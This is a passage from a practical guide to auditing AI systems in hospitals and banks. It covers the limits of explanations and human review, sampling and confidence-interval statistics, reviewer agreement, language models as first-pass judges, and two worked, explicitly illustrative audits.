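In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations are a poor way to decide whether to trust individual predictions. A clinician looking at a heat map still has to guess the reason for the prediction. The explanation can also be wrong, so she has to judge both it and the prediction. The researchers recommended that hospitals rely on thorough validation and considered explanations more useful to developers looking for faults.

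Jabbour's experiment supports this argument. The biased model made clinicians less accurate, and showing them the heat maps did not significantly reduce that loss. Comparing the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses in patients over 80 would have exposed the bias. Jabbour called for validation to find such bias before hospitals use a model.

However, validation measures performance across many patients, so it can't detect a mistyped potassium result in one patient's record, but a list of the inputs behind her score might reveal it. Validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every test hospital, such as relying on the patients' positioning in the COVID-19 X-rays. A US lender has to give a refused applicant specific reasons no matter how well its model performs. Much of the objection also doesn't apply to the readable models Rudin argues for, because the model itself is the explanation.

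The argument is also weaker against source links than against heat maps, because a physician can compare a statement with a scan report without knowing how the model works. She may still misjudge the source, as Chanda and colleagues' results show, but the evidence she needs is on the screen.

A hospital should therefore use validation results to decide whether to adopt a system. Clinicians can then use explanations and source links to look for problems that validation can't cover, such as a wrong input or an outdated source.

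### Regulators' doubts about human review

Human review is a common safeguard in medicine and finance, but some regulators have questioned whether it works. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (May 2026), Alexander reported that these included executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, who suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

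FDA's guidance on clinical decision support raises a similar concern about automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* criticizes the agency for citing only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The citation is weak, but the experiments by Jabbour, Dratsch and Chanda provide newer evidence that clinicians follow wrong automated advice. Those experiments didn't test urgent decisions, so FDA's claim that urgency worsens automation bias still needs better support.

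It is unclear whether human review adds anything when the system is usually right. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone scored 87 percent, not significantly different from the scores of either group of physicians using it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was right in 87.5 percent of decisions and the physicians it assisted were right in 82.6 percent, as calculated from the study's counts.

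These results don't justify removing the physician. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies have used written cases or structured tasks, where someone has already collected the relevant facts. In a clinic, the physician has to examine the patient and may be the only one to notice that the latest heart scan is four years old.

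Managers who set the conditions for a review share responsibility for the errors the reviewer misses. This applies, for example, when a bank gives its loan officer three minutes per application and no way to see how much each factor contributed to the model's score.

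## Auditing many cases and acting on the result

A loan officer with three minutes per application can't tell whether the AI-written paragraphs on his screen are wrong in one case out of fifty or one out of five. The bank can find out by giving experts enough time to check a sample of cases. Many organisations don't do this. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1 percent of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI systems after deployment in 2024.

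User complaints can't replace a sample, because people report only the errors they notice. They may also lose interest in reporting. Griot et al. found in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* that clinicians gave less feedback on an AI assistant in routine use than during the pilot.

### The steps of an audit

1. **Define errors.** Write down what counts as an error and how serious each kind is.
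2. **Draw the sample.** Choose cases at random, and add cases from groups where severe errors are likely.
3. **Judge first.** Experts write their own answers from the record before they see the AI's output, so that it doesn't anchor them.
4. **Compare.** The experts mark each difference between their answer and the output.
5. **Resolve disagreements.** Another expert decides the cases on which the reviewers differ.
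6. **Trace causes.** Use the logs, and change single facts in test copies.
7. **Decide.** Apply thresholds that the organisation set before it saw the results.
8. **Record.** Save the cases, the judgements and the decision.
9. **Repeat.** Run the audit again after each update to the model, its instructions or its library.

### Defining an error

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford Medicine monitors ChatEHR, a chat tool inside its patient records. Software adapted from VeriFact checked the summaries in a 10 percent sample of sessions and estimated that each contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict it). These figures don't show how many of the errors could harm a patient.

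Neither category includes omissions, which may be more common. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected ten physicians' comments on 147 summaries at UC San Diego Health for *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*. The physicians made 46 complaints about missing information and 5 about invented or wrong information. The tool used the original GPT-4, which could read only a few notes at once, so a current model may omit less. Physicians also criticized some summaries in writing after rating them positively on the vendor's form, so approval ratings don't measure how often summaries contain errors.

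A hospital can rate the severity of errors by adapting a scale planned for a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy (Azmi, Abdul Jalal and colleagues, 2025, *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial*). Critical errors could directly cause physical harm. Major errors are wrong advice that could spoil the preparation, and minor errors are faults such as ambiguous wording.

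The auditors also have to choose the unit in which they count errors, such as a sentence or a page. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. Of these, 1.47 percent were hallucinated, and 44 percent of the hallucinations, or about 0.65 percent of all sentences, could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If such errors fell at random on pages of forty sentences, 23 percent of the pages would contain at least one (1 − 0.9935⁴⁰). A physician acts on the whole page, so the page is usually the better unit. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* similarly counts a whole answer as wrong if it contains one clinically meaningful false statement.

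An AI's error rate is easier to judge when compared with the rate for human work. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Correctness did not differ significantly, but both reviewers trusted 95.5 percent of the physicians' summaries and 85.3 percent of the AI's.

### How many cases to check

An auditor who finds no serious errors in 299 random cases can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent. If the rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors in n cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 299. The rule of three, a shortcut that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples larger than 30, puts the upper limit on the rate at 3/n. After 50 cases with no serious errors, the rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

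When the auditor does find errors, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of cases with an error, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. A spreadsheet can do the calculation.

| Cases | Cases with an error | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.4–6.4% |
| 500 | 15 | 3% | 1.8–4.9% |

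The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Two hundred pages with forty statements each are not 8,000 independent cases, because one missing letter can make several statements on a page wrong.

The sample should include outputs that nobody would usually question. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has called normal, since no person would otherwise look at them. Similarly, a bank should sample approvals as well as refusals.

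### Rare errors and subgroups

Suppose 1 page in 1,000 contains a critical error. A random sample of 200 pages has only an 18 percent chance of including one, and it would take 2,995 clean pages to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

Experts can often guess where such errors will occur. Suppose 80 percent of them affect the 5 percent of patients whose doctors recently stopped or restarted a drug. The critical error rate in this group is then 1.6 percent, so a sample of 100 pages from the group has an 80 percent chance of including at least one critical error.

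The hospital still needs the random sample, because the experts may guess wrong and a targeted sample exaggerates the overall rate. It should report the two results separately, since combining them would give a small group of difficult patients too much weight.

Auditing subgroups takes more cases. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to groups such as patients of one age or sex. Each group needs its own sample, so showing a rate below 1 percent in each of eight groups takes 8 × 299 = 2,392 clean cases. Checking many groups also produces false alarms, because with eight separate 95 percent intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true rate is about one in three. The hospital should therefore choose a few groups in advance, for medical reasons or because the training data included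 few such patients.

### When reviewers disagree

Suppose two cardiologists independently check the same 200 pages for critical or major errors.

| | B finds an error | B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A finds an error** | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **A finds none** | 4 | 188 | 192 |
| **Total** | 9 | 191 | 200 |

They agree on 193 pages, or 96.5 percent. But two people who each flagged a few pages at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

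κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.965. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is (8/200 × 9/200) + (192/200 × 191/200) = 0.919. Kappa is therefore about 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It is so much lower than 96.5 percent because, as the table shows, both cardiologists flagged only 5 of the 12 pages that at least one of them flagged. Kappa also tends to be low when errors are rare, so an audit report should include the table.

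Experts sometimes disagree with each other more than with a model. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, two eye doctors judged the accuracy of answers to patients' questions, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.66. A language model doing the same task had a kappa of 0.79 with one doctor and 0.75 with the other.

A model that matches experts on an agreement score may not be as safe as they are, because the score can hide the errors that matter most. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 invented patients into three risk classes. Their kappas against an agreed standard ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, and five of eleven language models matched or beat the clinicians' pooled result. But several models misclassified patients by two classes, which no clinician did.

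The reviewers should discuss each disagreement after both have recorded their judgements. A reviewer who missed a fact can correct the judgement. If the reviewers understood the definition of an error differently, they should rewrite the definition and judge the affected cases again. Some disagreements will be real differences of medical opinion, as some were between the clinician and the reference panel in the VERDICT study. The reviewers can report these cases as contested and give the error rate with and without counting them as errors. If all seven disagreements in the table remained contested, the two rates would be 6 percent (12 of 200) and 2.5 percent (5 of 200).

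### Evaluation tools that need no code

Reviewers can run an audit like this in a shared spreadsheet. For automatic measures, they could use LLM-FACETS, the browser tool from Lucas and colleagues, once someone has installed it on the organisation's server. The user works through seven steps:

1. Choose a language model.
2. Choose whether and how to remove personal details.
3. Choose what to examine, such as whether sources support the answers.
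4. Select at least two measures of it, so that one can serve as a check on the other.
5. Upload a file of cases.
6. Compare the measures and inspect cases where they diverge.
7. Export the scores, settings and the judging models' written reasons.

For systems with retrieval, the tool scores whether the retrieved text is relevant, whether it supports each claim, and whether the answer addresses the question. It can also colour each token by its probability, from dark green (at least 0.8) to red (below 0.2). Its "jury" is a group of language models, which can come from different companies, that score the same answer. The user sees each score and how far the scores differ. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that a jury can't remove biases that all its models share.

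Data protection depends on the measure. Measures that compare an answer with a reference text by wording or similarity run entirely on the organisation's own server, but they would be a poor test of a patient summary, because similar wording doesn't show that the source supports the summary. The checks for support, relevance and token probability send text to an outside company's model, although the server doesn't store the data and the user's access keys stay in the browser between requests.

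The tool can first replace names with labels such as PERSON_1. Its built-in offline option looks for people, places, organisations, email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and internet addresses, so it may leave in dates of birth and hospital record numbers. Another option uses Google's Gemini to find the names, which presumably means sending Google the original text. A hospital should have its data protection officer approve the settings before anyone uploads a patient's record.

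Lucas and colleagues checked the tool's calculations in 267 test cases but have not tested it with domain experts or compliance officers. The scores from language models varied little over five runs, but consistent scores can still be wrong, or people can misread them. In one of the paper's invented examples, a support score of 0.6 is misread as three of five claims being unsupported. The score is the share of supported claims, so two are unsupported. In another, a compliance officer relies on the tool's "zero-transmission architecture" for patients' questions but selects two measures that send text to an outside model.

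*EvalSense* (2026) helps an organisation with the earlier decision of which evaluation method to use. It provides an interactive guide to choosing a method and an open-source library for testing whether that method works on the organisation's own task.

### A language model as first reader

In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, experts took an average of 600 seconds to score a record summary, and a language model took 22. At those rates, scoring 3,000 summaries would take experts 500 hours and the model about 18. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends letting a model handle routine cases and sending uncertain or high-stakes ones to experts.

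Models can do well on narrow tasks with clear rules. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model agreed with physicians on 93.1 percent of answers to patients' questions about surgery. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked the GPT-5.1 judges and found at least 95 percent precision and 96 percent recall, but the judges had simple tasks, such as finding the final diagnosis in a text.

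In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six models on harder tasks, using German clinical texts that experts had already judged. In letters to cancer patients, the best configuration found 90 percent of the major and critical errors but raised many false alarms. The worst configuration found 13 percent of these errors.

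The models' scores differed most from the experts' on texts where the experts all agreed, so a model's confidence on an "obvious" case doesn't justify skipping expert review. The models also favoured machine-written text more than the experts did. Experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6 percent of comparisons, and one of the better models did so in 66.3 percent. Detailed scoring rules made the models' scores less accurate, while worked examples helped three of the six. The researchers tested only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and stronger commercial models might do better. They conclude that these models can sort cases for experts but can't replace the experts.

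To check a first reader, experts have to look at pages it passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose it reads 3,000 pages and flags 240, and experts find real errors in 54 of those. They then read a random 300 of the 2,760 pages it passed and find errors in 2. This suggests it missed about 18 pages (2,760 × 2/300), so its recall is 54 / (54 + 18) = 75 percent. With only two errors in the sample, though, the recall could be from 45 to 91 percent. A hospital that needs a more precise estimate has to read more of the passed pages.

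### Thresholds for restricting or stopping use

Azmi and colleagues set their thresholds before the trial. Clinicians review a random 10 percent of chatbot sessions each week. A single critical error suspends the affected part of the chatbot. If at least 1 percent of the sessions reviewed over two weeks contain a major error, the team looks for the cause, corrects the chatbot and reviews 25 percent of sessions until the rate falls.

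The rule for critical errors is sound, but the 1 percent rule can't work as written in such a small trial. Only 48 patients use the chatbot, so two weeks of reviews probably cover just a few sessions. A single major error would put the observed rate far above 1 percent, and finding none would be weak evidence that the true rate is below it. A larger hospital can avoid this problem by comparing its threshold with the whole interval around the observed rate instead of the rate alone.

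Nobody has shown that a particular threshold prevents harm. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* also recommends setting the conditions for suspension in advance, but acknowledges that its proposals are untested. Deciding early prevents managers from relaxing the standard after seeing a bad result.

### An audit of the heart-failure summaries

The figures in this audit are illustrations. The hospital produces 3,000 heart-failure summaries a month. It defines a critical error as one that could directly cause serious harm and a major error as one that could change treatment, and counts omissions in both. It adopts these rules:

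| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Any critical error that the software caused | Suspend the affected part of the page the same day |
| Interval for critical and major errors entirely below 5% | Continue |
| Interval includes 5% | Restrict use and check more pages |
| Interval entirely above 5% | Stop using the tool |

An engineer draws 200 of the AI's pages at random and another 100 from patients whose doctors stopped or restarted a heart drug in the past year. For each patient, two cardiologists separately fill in a one-page form from the record. The form covers the latest ejection fraction and its date, current drugs, recent changes and the reasons for them, and anything that rules out a treatment. The cardiologists open the AI's page only after completing the form, then mark the differences.

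| Who | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two cardiologists | Complete the forms (10 minutes × 300 patients × 2) | 100 |
| Two cardiologists | Compare forms with pages (5 minutes × 300 × 2) | 50 |
| Third cardiologist | Decide 16 disagreements | 4 |
| Hospital engineer | Draw the sample, export pages and logs, run tests | 20 |
| Vendor | Trace causes and correct the software | 15 |

The kappa table shows the two cardiologists' judgements on the random pages. The third cardiologist confirms one of the seven disputed errors, bringing the number of random pages with an error to six, or 3 percent (interval 1.4 to 6.4 percent). In the targeted sample, eight pages contain a critical or major error. The one critical error is listing spironolactone as a current drug after the hospital had stopped it because of dangerously high potassium.

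The engineer compares the 14 faulty pages with their logs. In nine cases, the search missed a letter from another clinic. In four, the model had the right note but wrote the wrong fact, and in one the record itself was wrong. To confirm the main cause, the engineer adds the missing letters to test copies of the nine records, and seven of the new pages are correct.

The hospital hides the drug list on the page that day, and physicians go back to the list in the record. Because the interval for the random sample includes 5 percent, the hospital also restricts the tool to clinics where physicians have time to check each statement that affects treatment. If it had looked only at the observed rate of 3 percent, it would have changed nothing. It plans to check 300 more pages. If the rate stays at 3 percent, that would make 15 errors in 500 pages, and the whole interval would be below 5 percent.

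After the vendor corrects the search, the hospital runs the new version on saved copies of all 300 records. The cardiologists can reuse their forms, so reviewing the results takes them about 50 hours instead of 150. Similarly, whenever a developer updates or withdraws the model underlying ChatEHR, Shah and colleagues at Stanford rerun its automated tasks on a set of cases with clinicians' answers.

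But the vendor has now seen the old errors and may have fixed only those. So before the drug list goes back into use, the cardiologists check it for 299 new patients from the high-risk group, which takes about five minutes per patient. If they find no critical errors, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the critical error rate in that group is below 1 percent.

Patients and record-keeping change over time, which is a reason to repeat an audit even when the model has not been updated. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance got worse over time in 91 percent of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. The article recommends a plan for returning to the previous version if an update fails.

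The hospital keeps the following record:

- the definitions and thresholds, with the date it adopted them;
- the versions of the model, instructions and library;
- how the engineer drew both samples, and any cases left out;
- each cardiologist's form and first judgement, before any discussion;
- the third cardiologist's decisions and reasons;
- the results with their intervals, and the cause of each error;
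- the action taken, who approved it, and the date of the next audit.

If a language model acted as first reader, the record should also include its version and instructions. Pakull and colleagues suggest storing these details with each automatic verdict in the hospital's record system, so an auditor can later trace the verdict to the patient and to the software that produced it.

### A shorter audit at the bank

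These figures are also illustrative. The bank sends 2,400 refusals a quarter and wants to know how often the language model's paragraph gives the wrong reasons. A paragraph is wrong if it leaves out either of the two factors that counted most against the applicant, or presents something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. The bank will stop using the paragraphs in refusal notices if the whole interval for the error rate is above 1 percent.

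An engineer draws 300 refusals at random and exports the scoring model's list of contributions for each. A compliance officer reads each list, writes down the two main reasons, then opens the paragraph and compares it with them. At six minutes per case, this takes 30 hours. A colleague independently repeats 60 of the cases, which takes another 6 hours.

They find 12 wrong paragraphs, or 4 percent, with an interval of 2.3 to 6.9 percent. So about 55 to 165 applicants may have received wrong reasons that quarter. The bank stops using the paragraphs and writes its notices from reason codes based on the contributions. Its lawyers decide whether to correct the notices it has already sent.

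The logs show that in 9 of the 12 cases the list of contributions arrived late, and the language model wrote its paragraph without it. The vendor changes the software so that a paragraph appears only after the list has arrived. In the other three cases, the paragraph reversed the direction of a factor. The bank therefore runs the new version on 300 different refusals before using the paragraphs again, and saves both sets of results for its examiners.

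This audit covers the reasons for refusals, not whether the refusals were right. To check the scores, the bank needs the outcomes analysis that the banking agencies recommend.
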